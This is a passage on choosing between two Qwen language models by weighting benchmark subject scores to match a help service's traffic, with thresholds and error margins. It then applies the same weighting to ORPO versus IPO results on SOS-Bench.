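| Technology | 84.7% | 75.1% | +9.6 |
| Science | 82.9% | 81.6% | +1.3 |
| Humanities and social science | 69.8% | 72.3% | −2.5 |
| Social intelligence | 53.2% | 57.7% | −4.5 |
| Culture | 64.7% | 69.8% | −5.1 |
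| Art and sports | 61.0% | 66.2% | −5.2 |

Suppose the target use is a technical help service whose logs contain 40% technology, 20% science, 20% humanities and social science, 10% culture, and 5% each of the other two subjects. Qwen3-30B wins by 2.6 points if the subjects are weighted by these shares, but would lose by 1.1 if they were weighted equally.

The report should then give the weights at which the winner changes. If the other five subjects keep equal shares, Qwen3-30B takes the lead when either technology exceeds 25% of the set or science exceeds 54%. Removing any one of the other four subjects from the equally weighted set would not change the winner.

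These thresholds are estimates and need a margin of error. If each subject's difference had a standard error of 1.5 points, neither model would be significantly ahead when technology's share was between about 16% and 36%. That range includes equal weights, so Qwen3-Next-80B's 1.1-point lead would not be significant.

Nearly all of Qwen3-30B's 9.6-point lead in technology comes from one of the category's 16 subcategories, questions about AI, where it scores 87.5% and Qwen3-Next-80B scores 51.8%. The two models' average scores over the other 15 subcategories, weighted equally, are within 0.3 points of each other. Without the AI questions, Qwen3-Next-80B would instead win for the help service by 1.4 points. Before recommending either model, the experimenter should read the AI questions and check how many of them the service's users really ask.

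The same calculation works for alignment methods. In Feuer and colleagues' SOS-Bench results, ORPO leads IPO by 4.3 points on instruction following and 2.3 on world knowledge, but trails by 5.4 on safety. If a point counts the same on all three, ORPO wins by 0.4 points with equal weights. IPO wins if safety gets more than 38% of the weight and the other two split the rest equally. That threshold is rough because the instruction-following scores are imprecise.
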